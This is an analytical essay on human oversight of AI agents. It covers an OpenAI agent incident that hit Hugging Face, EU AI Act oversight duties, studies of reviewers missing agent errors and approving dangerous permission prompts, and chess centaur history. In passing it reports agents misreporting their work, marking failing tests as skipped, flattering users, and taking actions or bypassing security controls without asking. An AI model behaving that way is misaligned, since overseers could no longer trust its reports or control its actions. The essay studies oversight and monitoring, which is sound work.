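A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, but this was one of several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). CyberScoop reports that, by OpenAI's account, the underlying behaviour had appeared in its research environment more than two months before the incident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. An alert helps only if someone with the authority to stop the agents receives it, takes it seriously and acts.

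The incident shows that a person can't supervise this many agents by reading what they write. It isn't evidence of whether approval gates work, because no person was in the agents' loop. OpenAI calls for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". In the technical report on the incident, which METR did not check, OpenAI also states that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. If that is right, suitable monitoring already existed, but OpenAI had not applied it effectively to its own research.

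Automatic monitoring still requires people, but it changes what they do. Software can read every message and pause the agents when something looks wrong, while people decide in advance what should trigger a pause and then whether the agents may continue. Approval gates can also reduce the amount people have to review. Nobody can review 70,000 messages in five days, but a person could review a request to connect to another company's systems, as long as the agents have no other way to reach those systems.

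### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require some forms of human control over "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. An agent that helps an employer choose between candidates would normally be covered, while one that rebooks flights generally would not.

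Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The necessary measures depend on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context in which people use it. A provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

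- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

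Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to give people the means to control a system, but it doesn't require approval before every action or set a minimum share of errors that people must catch. The duty to let people reverse an output is harder to meet for an agent than for a system that only gives advice. An employer can disregard a poor ranking of candidates, but it can't take back rejection letters that an agent has already emailed. The provider may therefore need to add an approval step before the agent sends them.

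None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The package entered into force on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reported that month. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

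## Do people notice when an agent goes wrong?

The power to stop or overrule an agent is useful only to someone who notices its mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why this is hard. When a machine takes over routine work, the people who used to do it become its supervisors and lose the practice they need to step in when it fails. The junior pilots of Air France Flight 447 lacked this practice when the autopilot switched off.

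Later research added two problems of attention, summarised in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). The first is complacency, where people watch a system less closely when it has been reliable. The second is automation bias, where people accept a machine's recommendation instead of looking for evidence. A complacent user might not open the report an agent has written. A user with automation bias might read it, see a figure that looks odd, and assume that the agent is right.

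### Programmers and silent defects

Dissanayake and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. The interviewees checked its work less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, and after it had done well for a while. Some did this deliberately, while others realised only later, including one who became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. One interviewee described long exchanges with an agent in which they mostly answered "yes" or "no" or told it to fix something. A person can therefore take part at every step without judging any of the work.

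The researchers then ran an experiment with 36 programmers, most of whom rated their Python skills as intermediate. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could hand in a function only once it passed a set of automatic checks, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. The researchers decided in advance how good the agent's first attempt would be:

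- In two tasks, the code was correct.
- In two, it had a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement but passed the checks.
- In two, it had a visible failure, so the checks failed and a comment explained the problem.

In one of the tasks with a silent defect, the function meant to calculate a customer's balance ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example supplied with the task might not reveal this. A programmer who entered a charge and an equal refund would see the error at once, because the balance should be zero.

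The programmers readily identified the visible failures, unsurprisingly, since a comment described each fault and they couldn't hand in the work until the checks passed. But they fixed the silent defect in only 28 of the 71 tasks with a recorded outcome (39 per cent). The rate varied from 8 per cent on the hardest task to 75 per cent on the easiest, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

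Most of the programmers who missed a defect had tried to check the code. The researchers traced what happened in each of the 71 tasks:

| What the programmer did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
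| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

General checks included rerunning the supplied example and asking the agent to check its own code. These take effort and feel like oversight, but they find a defect only by luck. To find one reliably, the programmer has to think of a specific way the code could be wrong, test for it, and interpret the result correctly.

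More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. These figures are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many defects people fixed.

The programmers' confidence was a poor guide to whether their code was right. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79 per cent), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed them how well their solutions had performed, but their confidence was no better a guide in the next three.

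Programmers' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect but missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough, out of 5, on the one they fixed. Programmers also spent longer on tasks where they found the defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), though some of the extra time must have gone into repairing it. Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably distinguished the people who caught a defect from those who missed it. These signals would therefore be a poor way for software to detect whether a user is paying proper attention.

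People fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51 per cent in the last three. They checked just as often in both halves, but their later checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. Seeing their earlier mistakes or practising with the interface may have helped.

A visible failure may also have made people more alert for a short time. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct piece of code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is only weak evidence that one success can make people complacent again.

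The experiment could overstate how often people miss defects in real work, since some participants said they put in less effort because the tasks seemed unimportant. It could also understate the rate, since two thirds of the agent's first attempts were faulty and half of those failed openly, which should have made people more suspicious than a mostly reliable agent would.

### Reading the record of an agent's work

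Someone who asks an agent to research a question often has only the answer and a record of how the agent got there, whereas a programmer can run a function to see if it works. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, using Magentic-UI, of how well people find errors in such records. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology company.

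In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and checked the results. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer. Another participant was ordering food and believed the agent had put three items in the cart, as recorded in its log, but the cart contained only two.

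Participants found the records long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter forms: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to screenshots, and a list of requirements and assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the summary and 65 per cent with the list. The researchers tested each form on different tasks, which may explain some of this difference.

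The reasons participants gave suggest why the flowchart did worst. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price along the way, and a diagram of the plan makes it look convincing without showing the mistake.

For the third study, the researchers built a display around the list. It marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown, showed the agent's assumptions, and linked each item to the relevant part of the record. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half with this display and half with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong.

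| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second and third rows are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published. They show that the small rise in accuracy came entirely from people no longer rejecting correct answers. People accepted almost half of the wrong answers with either display, and were more confident when they did so with the new one. The study had so few participants that the estimates are very uncertain, and only the rise in confidence is hard to explain by chance.

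One cause may be that the researchers, who added the marks by hand, based them on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly stated that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. Such a display makes the agent's account easier to follow but doesn't correct its errors.

### Which failures people expect to miss

One way agents go wrong is by misreporting their own work. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent behaving in a way the user hadn't expected. About one in ten of these descriptions involved an agent misreporting what it had done. One user found that an agent had reported updating all 15 files but had left one unchanged.

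The researchers sorted the descriptions into 23 types of failure. They then had 73 experienced users each read short scenarios of five types and rate how serious the failure was and how easy it would be to notice. The more serious people considered a type of failure, the harder they expected it to be to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61 across the 23 types). They rated bypassing a security control as the most serious type. They also considered it serious when an agent took a major action without asking, and they expected both failures to be hard to notice. They thought it mattered little if an agent was mistaken about which tools it had.

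These are expectations, not measurements of what people detect. The two ratings may also be linked, since a failure can seem more serious because it would go unnoticed. But the pattern fits the programming experiment, in which people dealt with the obvious failures and missed most of the others.

The survey also shows why users' experience is a weak guide to how often agents fail. Only 1 of 14 people said an agent had exposed their private information, while 15 of 17 had seen one give in to the user against the evidence. Users can see flattery and agreement in the chat, but they may never find out about a leak. People who reported experiencing a type of failure also rated it easier to notice than people who didn't, but the second group would include anyone who had experienced the failure without noticing it.

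People also forget the failures they have noticed. When Mittal and colleagues asked participants to recall a failure before showing them any scenarios, only half described a specific one. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later read a scenario about it said they had experienced it.

### What people do with permission prompts

Approval gates depend on people reading the requests. The most data on whether they do comes from permission prompts in Claude Code, though it was published by Anthropic, which makes the product. Users approve 97 per cent of these prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

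A high approval rate like this can mean that the agent is good, that the reviewer is careless, or both. If 10 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent, and someone who clicks "yes" every time would approve 100 per cent. A reviewer who refused 30 of the 1,000 at random would match the real figure of 97 per cent but catch, on average, fewer than one of the ten dangerous commands.

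To separate these explanations, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did nothing. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. People caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts.

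The result is strong evidence that people can approve obviously dangerous requests out of habit. The rate may differ in real work, because the testers were using a test environment with none of their own code at risk. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

When reviewers catch so few mistakes, each mistake must do more damage before an approval gate is worth having. In the earlier deletion example, a gate with a perfect reviewer broke even when each wrong deletion lost 50 minutes. If the reviewer catches 13.6 per cent of mistakes, the break-even loss rises to about six hours, and at 5 per cent it is almost 17 hours.

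Anthropic ran the same commands through "auto mode", in which an automated check, instead of the user, blocks actions it classifies as risky. The check blocked 937 of the commands, or 89 per cent. Adding the 6 that only the testers caught would have raised the total to 943. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often auto mode would have blocked harmless ones.

The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model rated 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task.

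Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default for many users from 14 August 2026, so it had an interest in the outcome. In his comment on the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests for confirmation wear people down. But he points out that the automated check still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and asks for more independent evidence that it can resist attackers who hide instructions in the material an agent reads.

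Many users have stopped reviewing each action. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips approval altogether.

An earlier report, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), relates these habits to experience. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the share was more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops.)

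Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs correcting. That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of how many errors people notice, because someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and has less need to interrupt. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), but in 17 per cent of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic's model Claude assigned these reasons, and the company couldn't check the underlying conversations by hand because of privacy concerns.

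The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less enthusiastic reading of the same data, noting that even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of turns pass without intervening. Most of those turns may have needed no correction, but we can't tell without a count of the errors in them, which neither of Anthropic's reports gives.

### Do people lose the skill to check?

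The evidence so far is mainly about attention. Bainbridge was also concerned that people who stop doing a job lose the ability to judge it. In the interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one graduate student said that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI generated everything. A participant in the experiment said that people often finish work with AI without learning from it. In research on its own engineers and researchers, Anthropic also describes maintaining technical expertise as an open question.

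These are people's impressions and concerns, and the experiment didn't track anyone's skills over time. Skill did matter for noticing errors, though, as advanced programmers fixed over three times the share of silent defects that beginners did. If delegating work erodes that skill, or stops beginners from acquiring it, oversight will get worse even if people pay as much attention as before. But the programmers who used agents most were no worse at finding defects than the others, which is weak evidence against a large loss of skill so far. With 36 people, the experiment could easily have missed a smaller loss, and skilled programmers may have been the first to take up agents, which could hide a loss.

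A proper test would compare people who delegate their work for some months with similar people who don't, and measure how well both groups do the work unaided before and after. It would also need to distinguish losing a skill from never gaining it, because a senior programmer who is out of practice might recover quickly, while someone who has always delegated would have no skill to recover.

### Remedies and how far researchers have tested them

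Several remedies address the problems of attention directly, but the tests so far cover only parts of them.

| Problem | Proposed remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty work passes the available checks | Tests that expose more failures, and a clear statement of what they leave out | People deal with failures they can see, but Dissanayake and colleagues didn't test whether better tests help |
| The record is too long to search | Requirements and assumptions linked to the record | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found no increase in errors caught, and more confidence in wrong answers |
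| The record lists actions in order and doesn't show their purpose | A record organised by goal, with screenshots or replays as evidence | Mittal and colleagues propose this but didn't test it |
| People approve requests out of habit | Automated checks for routine actions, and fewer but weightier approvals | Anthropic tested the automated check, but not whether people review more carefully when asked less often |

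Making failures visible is the most promising of these for work such as programming, where a computer can run the tests. Anyone can then see a problem without first suspecting it, but someone still has to think of the right test. Some programmers in the experiment asked the agent to write the tests, which can help if the person understands what they cover. If the agent has misunderstood a requirement, though, its tests may contain the same misunderstanding. The agent also needs to be prevented from changing the tests. One Reddit user reported that an agent asked to make failing tests pass marked them to be skipped instead.

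Organising a record by goal should make it easier to see why the agent did something. But a clearer layout can reassure people without helping them to find errors, as happened with the similar list of requirements that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested. Mittal and colleagues suggest adding evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account, such as screenshots or short video replays. Looking at a screenshot of the cart would have helped the participant who trusted the log of three items. However, Magentic-UI already provided screenshots, and participants often didn't look at all of them.

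In earlier experiments on AI advice, researchers also tested "cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a problem before or while they see the AI's answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest trying it with agents' records. It would take up the user's time on every task, including those the agent got right.

Removing trivial approval prompts should help if prompts tire people, but it would probably not be enough, because even early in a session people missed five dangerous commands in six. Detection fell from 17 to 5 per cent over the session, which is part of the case for fewer approvals.

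Whether people notice a problem may depend on what the agent asks them to review. Claude Code users approve nearly every command, but they reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. Some may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they have spotted an error, but the rate suggests that people read plans and form a view of them. A plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms of the user's goals, while a single command may mean little to someone who hasn't followed the previous 50.

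Developers could therefore ask for approval of the plan and of the few later actions that nobody can undo. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Claude classed only 0.8 per cent as irreversible. Someone who reviewed only those would see about one request for every 125 actions, and could spend several minutes on each instead of a few seconds. For the other actions, developers would rely on automated checks and on being able to undo mistakes. Researchers could test this arrangement by planting dangerous actions among the rarer requests and measuring how often people refuse them.

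## Does the case hold as agents become more capable?

Human correction is useful only while an agent makes mistakes that people can correct. Zou and colleagues allow for this by arguing for collaboration "for now". Their strongest critics expect people to become a bottleneck, because the help that weak agents need slows down strong ones and sometimes makes their work worse.

### The bottleneck view

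The economist Arnold Kling argues in *Computers win the race* that computers improve much faster than people, so a computer that has nearly caught up with people at some task will probably be far ahead within a few years. He was responding to another economist, Tyler Cowen, who had written of chess teams that "the human now adds absolutely nothing".

The essayist Gwern puts a time limit on the partnership. *Gwern about centaurs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises his view as being that no useful combination of person and machine will last more than ten years, "as humans soon will be only a liability". (A centaur is a team of a person and a computer.)

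Behavioral Scientist's *Don't Touch the Computer* reaches a similar conclusion from studies of people who could see an algorithm's results when making decisions. The algorithm usually improved their decisions, but the most accurate method was often to "fire the human and rely on the algorithm alone". The meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern when the AI alone outperformed the human alone.

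All of these writers discuss chess, the field with the longest record of people working with machines that can beat them.

### When people stopped adding strength in chess

In chess, people remained useful after machines overtook them. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, where players could use any computer help they liked, teams of people and computers still outperformed both the best people and the best machines, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024). Two American amateurs won the first event, which suggests that the teams needed skill with the programs more than mastery of chess.

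Kenneth Regan, an expert on computer chess, gives a more mixed picture in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He compared 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments with 849 by computers alone in the same years, judging both with a later program, Stockfish 4. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'. Many of the computers with the smallest errors had played in matches with more thinking time, so this comparison doesn't settle who was stronger.

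In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), Cowen lists what the person contributed. They could direct the program's search towards promising moves, manage its time, and prepare traps for an opponent's program. They could also notice where several programs disagreed and have them look more closely at those positions. Whether this helped depended on how much time the players had:

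| Time allowed | Did the person add strength? |
|---|---|
| 30 or 60 seconds a game | Not for some time before 2013 |
| 90 minutes a game | Yes in about 2008, but by 2013 some players thought not |
| About a day a move | Yes, in the opinion of players in 2013 |

The entries for 2013 are based on a discussion among players, and Cowen called for more systematic tests. The entries are still plausible, because a person with only a few seconds has no time to improve on the program's choice but can still make a mistake.

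Cowen expected people's ability to compare chess programs to remain useful longest. In Marginal Revolution's *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (2018), he thought AlphaZero, a much stronger program, had ended the partnership between people and programs for the time being, but that people might return once several such programs existed and disagreed. By 2024, several existed and another program was choosing between them, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024).

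The best case for a lasting human role is correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult computers. The winner of the 18th world championship won eight of his 14 games, according to the ICCF's official results table, *WC18/Final, World Championship 18 Final*. Jon Edwards won the 32nd with only two wins. One came from an opponent's clerical error, as he acknowledges in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). The other came when an opponent left the tournament, according to a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?*

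Edwards describes how he used to win. Before one game, he studied an opening in which a standard book gave only one move for White. The programs of the time also favoured that move because it kept an extra pawn, although it led to a certain draw. Edwards prepared a different move, which led to a winning position too far ahead for the programs to detect.

In the 32nd final, Edwards tried something similar against Sergey Osipov. The position was largely locked, and his plan required Osipov to advance a pawn three squares. After 37 moves of manoeuvring, the pawn had advanced one square. Edwards believed he could force it to advance again, but only by making more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed Osipov to claim a draw. He changed his plan, but the game still ended in a draw.

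Edwards writes that strong events now regularly end without a win. In the chess site thread *ELO rating*, a player counted 126 draws and no wins in the 33rd ICCF World Championship final. In another forum thread, *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, Uski (2023) reported nine wins, which appeared after one of the players died. These counts are informal, but they fit Edwards's account.

The large number of draws doesn't prove that people add nothing. Two equally good teams will often draw, and perhaps nobody can win against good enough defence. To find out whether people help, someone would have to match teams like Edwards's against the same programs running alone on equally powerful computers. Commenters on LessWrong proposed tests of this kind, but nobody in the discussion could name one that had been run.

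The record therefore supports part of the bottleneck view. People stopped helping in faster games, and someone automated even the role Cowen had expected to last. But people remained useful for about a decade after a machine beat the world champion, and longer in slow games. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) describes this as a moving boundary between tasks where a person improves the result and tasks where the stronger member of the team does at least as well alone. As machines improve, one human contribution can become redundant or harmful while another becomes useful.

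Chess is also an unusually favourable case for machines, because the rules define winning and both sides see the whole board. A chess program never has to find out which cabin a traveller wants or whether it may spend their money. When one LessWrong commenter objected that nobody can generalise from such games to everything people do, Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov had been happy to generalise while chess favoured the human-machine partnership. That is a fair criticism of them, but it doesn't answer the objection.

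### Where help starts to hurt

HAS-Bench provides rough numbers for testing the claim that people make strong agents perform worse. A person raises the success rate only if $s$, the share of tasks the agent solves alone, is below $r/(r+b)$, where $r$ is the rescue rate and $b$ is the break rate. For GPT-4.1 on coding tasks, $r$ was 34 per cent and $b$ was 20 per cent, so the limit is about 63 per cent. GPT-4.1 solved 39 per cent alone, well below that limit. At the same rates, an agent that solved 80 per cent alone would lose about 9 percentage points with a person involved.

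The limit depends on the agent as well as the tasks. The coding results of Wu and colleagues imply limits of about 59 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, 46 for GPT-4.1-mini, 31 for DeepSeek-V3 and 2 for Llama-3.1-8B. An agent gains much from help only if it often fails alone and is good enough to use the help, so very weak agents also gain little. Llama couldn't turn the user's input into working code, and its rescue rate was therefore close to zero.

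As agents improve, both rates will change, and either could move in the critics' favour or against them. The rescue rate falls if the remaining failures are problems that the person can't solve either, and rises if the agent fails mainly because it lacks a fact that the person could supply. A better agent might break fewer tasks because it recognises bad advice, or more because it follows instructions faithfully even when they are wrong.

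The room for human error shrinks quickly, though. Rearranging the formula shows that a person helps only if

$$b < r\,\frac{1-s}{s}.$$

Suppose the rescue rate, the share of the agent's failures that the person fixes, stays at 34 per cent as agents improve. If the agent solves half the tasks alone, the person can spoil up to 34 per cent of its successes before the team does worse than the agent alone. That limit falls to 3.8 per cent if the agent solves 90 per cent of tasks, and to about 0.35 per cent if it solves 99 per cent. A reviewer who wrongly changes one correct result in 50 would therefore still improve overall results with the 90 per cent agent, but would worsen them with the 99 per cent agent.

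But the person doesn't have to take part in every task. Suppose an agent can solve 90 per cent of tasks alone and asks for help with only some tasks. If GPT-4.1's coding rates apply to the tasks it asks about, the team gains as long as the agent is more than about five times as likely to ask on tasks it would fail alone as on tasks it would solve alone ($0.9 \times 0.20 / (0.1 \times 0.34) \approx 5.3$). The critics' argument is therefore strongest against having a person review every task. A strong agent that can detect when it is likely to fail can still benefit from help, although the models in HiL-Bench often couldn't detect this.

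### How much help agents still get

METR estimates the length of tasks an agent can complete alone, measured by how long they take a skilled person. An agent's "50 per cent time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR estimated the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In May, it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

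In March, METR corrected a modelling assumption behind these figures, which reduced the values for recent AI models by up to 20 per cent. It also considers any value above 16 hours unreliable, because its current tasks can't measure such long horizons well. The results therefore show rapid progress, but they don't establish how capable the strongest agents are now.

A success rate of 50 per cent is also too low for most unsupervised work, so METR calculates a shorter horizon at 80 per cent. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the 80 per cent horizon was doubling about every four months. Under the earlier formula for a chain of independent steps, an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours would have an 80 per cent horizon of about five hours and a 99 per cent horizon of about 14 minutes. Real agents don't follow that formula closely, but an agent can complete 16-hour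 tasks half the time and still need checking on short ones.

Time horizons measure what agents can do alone. The best sources on how much people still take part are the accounts AI companies compile and publish about their own work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) claims that the company's systems can now do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them between January and July. Success rates generally rose, but over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

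OpenAI presents this as evidence that agents still need a lot of steering. That is probably right, but the figure doesn't show how many of the tasks would have failed without intervention. Some researchers may have stepped in to save time or because they had changed their minds. OpenAI would have to rerun the same tasks without intervention to find out how many fail.

The report also describes a change in what people do. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 working days of work for every working day of the research staff. A person who did nothing but supervise that work would have about 19 minutes for each hour of it. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, as an automated researcher that could set its own research questions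 and run experiments with less human input.

Anthropic, which uses a different measure, reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work that Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work. In an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, most said that they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

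Judgement about research may not remain a human strength for long either. According to gentic.news's summary of Anthropic's figures, the company compared people's choice of the next step in research sessions with a model's. The model's choice was better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025, and a newer model's was better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. These results depend on how Anthropic decided which step was better. If they hold up, better agents could also take over choosing the next step.

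Staff estimates of how much AI helps are less reliable. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had coding agents, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview had increased output fourfold, and Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an Anthropic risk report, also notes that accurate answers to such surveys are hard to get. It adds that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating all of it.

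### When people set the pace

People can also become a bottleneck without making a single mistake. As Claude writes more of Anthropic's code, human review has become the slowest part of the process, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic describes this as an example of Amdahl's law, which gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a job. If people's share of the original working time is $h$ and the rest becomes $k$ times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

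$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}.$$

Suppose review takes a fifth of the time needed to produce some software. If an agent does everything else ten times faster, the whole job becomes only 3.6 times faster. However fast the agent gets, the whole job can't become more than five times faster unless review takes less time. A company then has a strong reason to review less, even if review is still catching errors.

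How much this matters depends on the value of speed. In the LessWrong discussion of chess, one commenter notes that a stock-trading program can react in under 10 milliseconds, while a person takes about 250, so requiring a person in the loop would make the program useless. Another replies that many important decisions, such as whom to hire, gain little from being made 100 times faster. It takes months to learn whether the choice was good, and an extra hour of thought adds almost nothing to that time.

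Outside the AI companies, use of AI hasn't moved steadily towards full automation. Anthropic classified 52 per cent of conversations on Claude.ai in November 2025 as collaborative, 5 points more than in its previous report, while the share in which users handed over the task fell 4 points to 45 per cent. New features may have caused the shift, and the data are almost a year old. They also cover a chat product, where people would be more likely to collaborate than when they use a coding agent. But Anthropic's Economic Index report finds that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer, so users still have reasons to stay involved in those tasks.

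### What better agents can't replace

More capable agents are most likely to replace humans in correcting errors and supplying expert knowledge, because agents can become more accurate and learn more. But greater ability doesn't by itself give an agent knowledge of a person's private preferences, the authority to decide or responsibility for the result.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) lists human strengths of both kinds. King, who builds robots that do scientific research, thinks people are still better at practical laboratory work, social understanding and identifying questions that matter, not just ones that are easy to answer. A machine might learn all of these. He also includes moral responsibility, which nobody acquires simply by becoming more skilled.

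Agents can learn preferences, which weakens the distinction. The CIPHER algorithm learned them from people's edits, and an agent with years of a traveller's bookings might predict their choice of flight almost perfectly. It would still have learned this from the traveller, but it would no longer have to ask. Its predictions will fail when something has changed that it can't see, such as a new baby or a bad back. They are also unreliable when the traveller has no settled preference and decides only after seeing the options.

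Even an agent that could perfectly predict what a user would agree to would still need the user's permission. Similarly, a bank clerk who knows that a customer would agree to a transfer must wait for the customer to agree before making it.

People can give an agent permission in advance. A traveller could tell an agent to accept any change that costs less than $100 and still gets them home by six. The traveller would then set the limits once instead of approving most changes individually. As the agent became more reliable, the traveller would have good reason to widen those limits. But the traveller would still have to decide whether to widen them or later withdraw permission, because the agent's ability alone doesn't give it the authority to do so.

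Responsibility doesn't require a person to be involved in every task. A travel company could let its agent work alone and promise to pay for any wrong booking. This might be fairer than asking an employee to approve hundreds of bookings an hour and blaming them for the bad ones, making them what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The company can change the system and, unlike the agent, has its own money to pay compensation and can answer to a court.

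People therefore have a lasting role in setting goals, granting authority and answering for harm, but they can do much of this before or after the task. In a human-agent system, by definition, a person takes part while the agent works. The critics could be right that this will become rare for many tasks, even if people still set the goals and grant authority.

Cardiff University's *Leave it to the Machines?* argues that the more capable AI becomes, the more people need to learn to delegate to it in ways that fit with a good human life. To delegate well, people have to know both which tasks the agent can do and which choices they would regret giving up.

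### Judging work that you couldn't have done

To decide how much to delegate, a person has to judge the agent's work, which is harder when they couldn't have done it themselves. OpenAI warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. Similarly, Edwards had missed serious errors in almost all the correspondence games he was proudest of, and learned of them only when he checked the games with modern programs that played better than he did.

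*Modeling the Centaur* paired Leela, a chess program far stronger than any person, with Maia, a program that imitates human play, and tested how well a chess expert could tell which to follow in a given position. A team that always chose correctly could in principle do much better than Leela alone. But the expert could identify only a small part of the positions where following Maia would help, and the benefit of their expertise soon levelled off. A weaker player can therefore be worth following in some positions even when nobody can reliably identify them.

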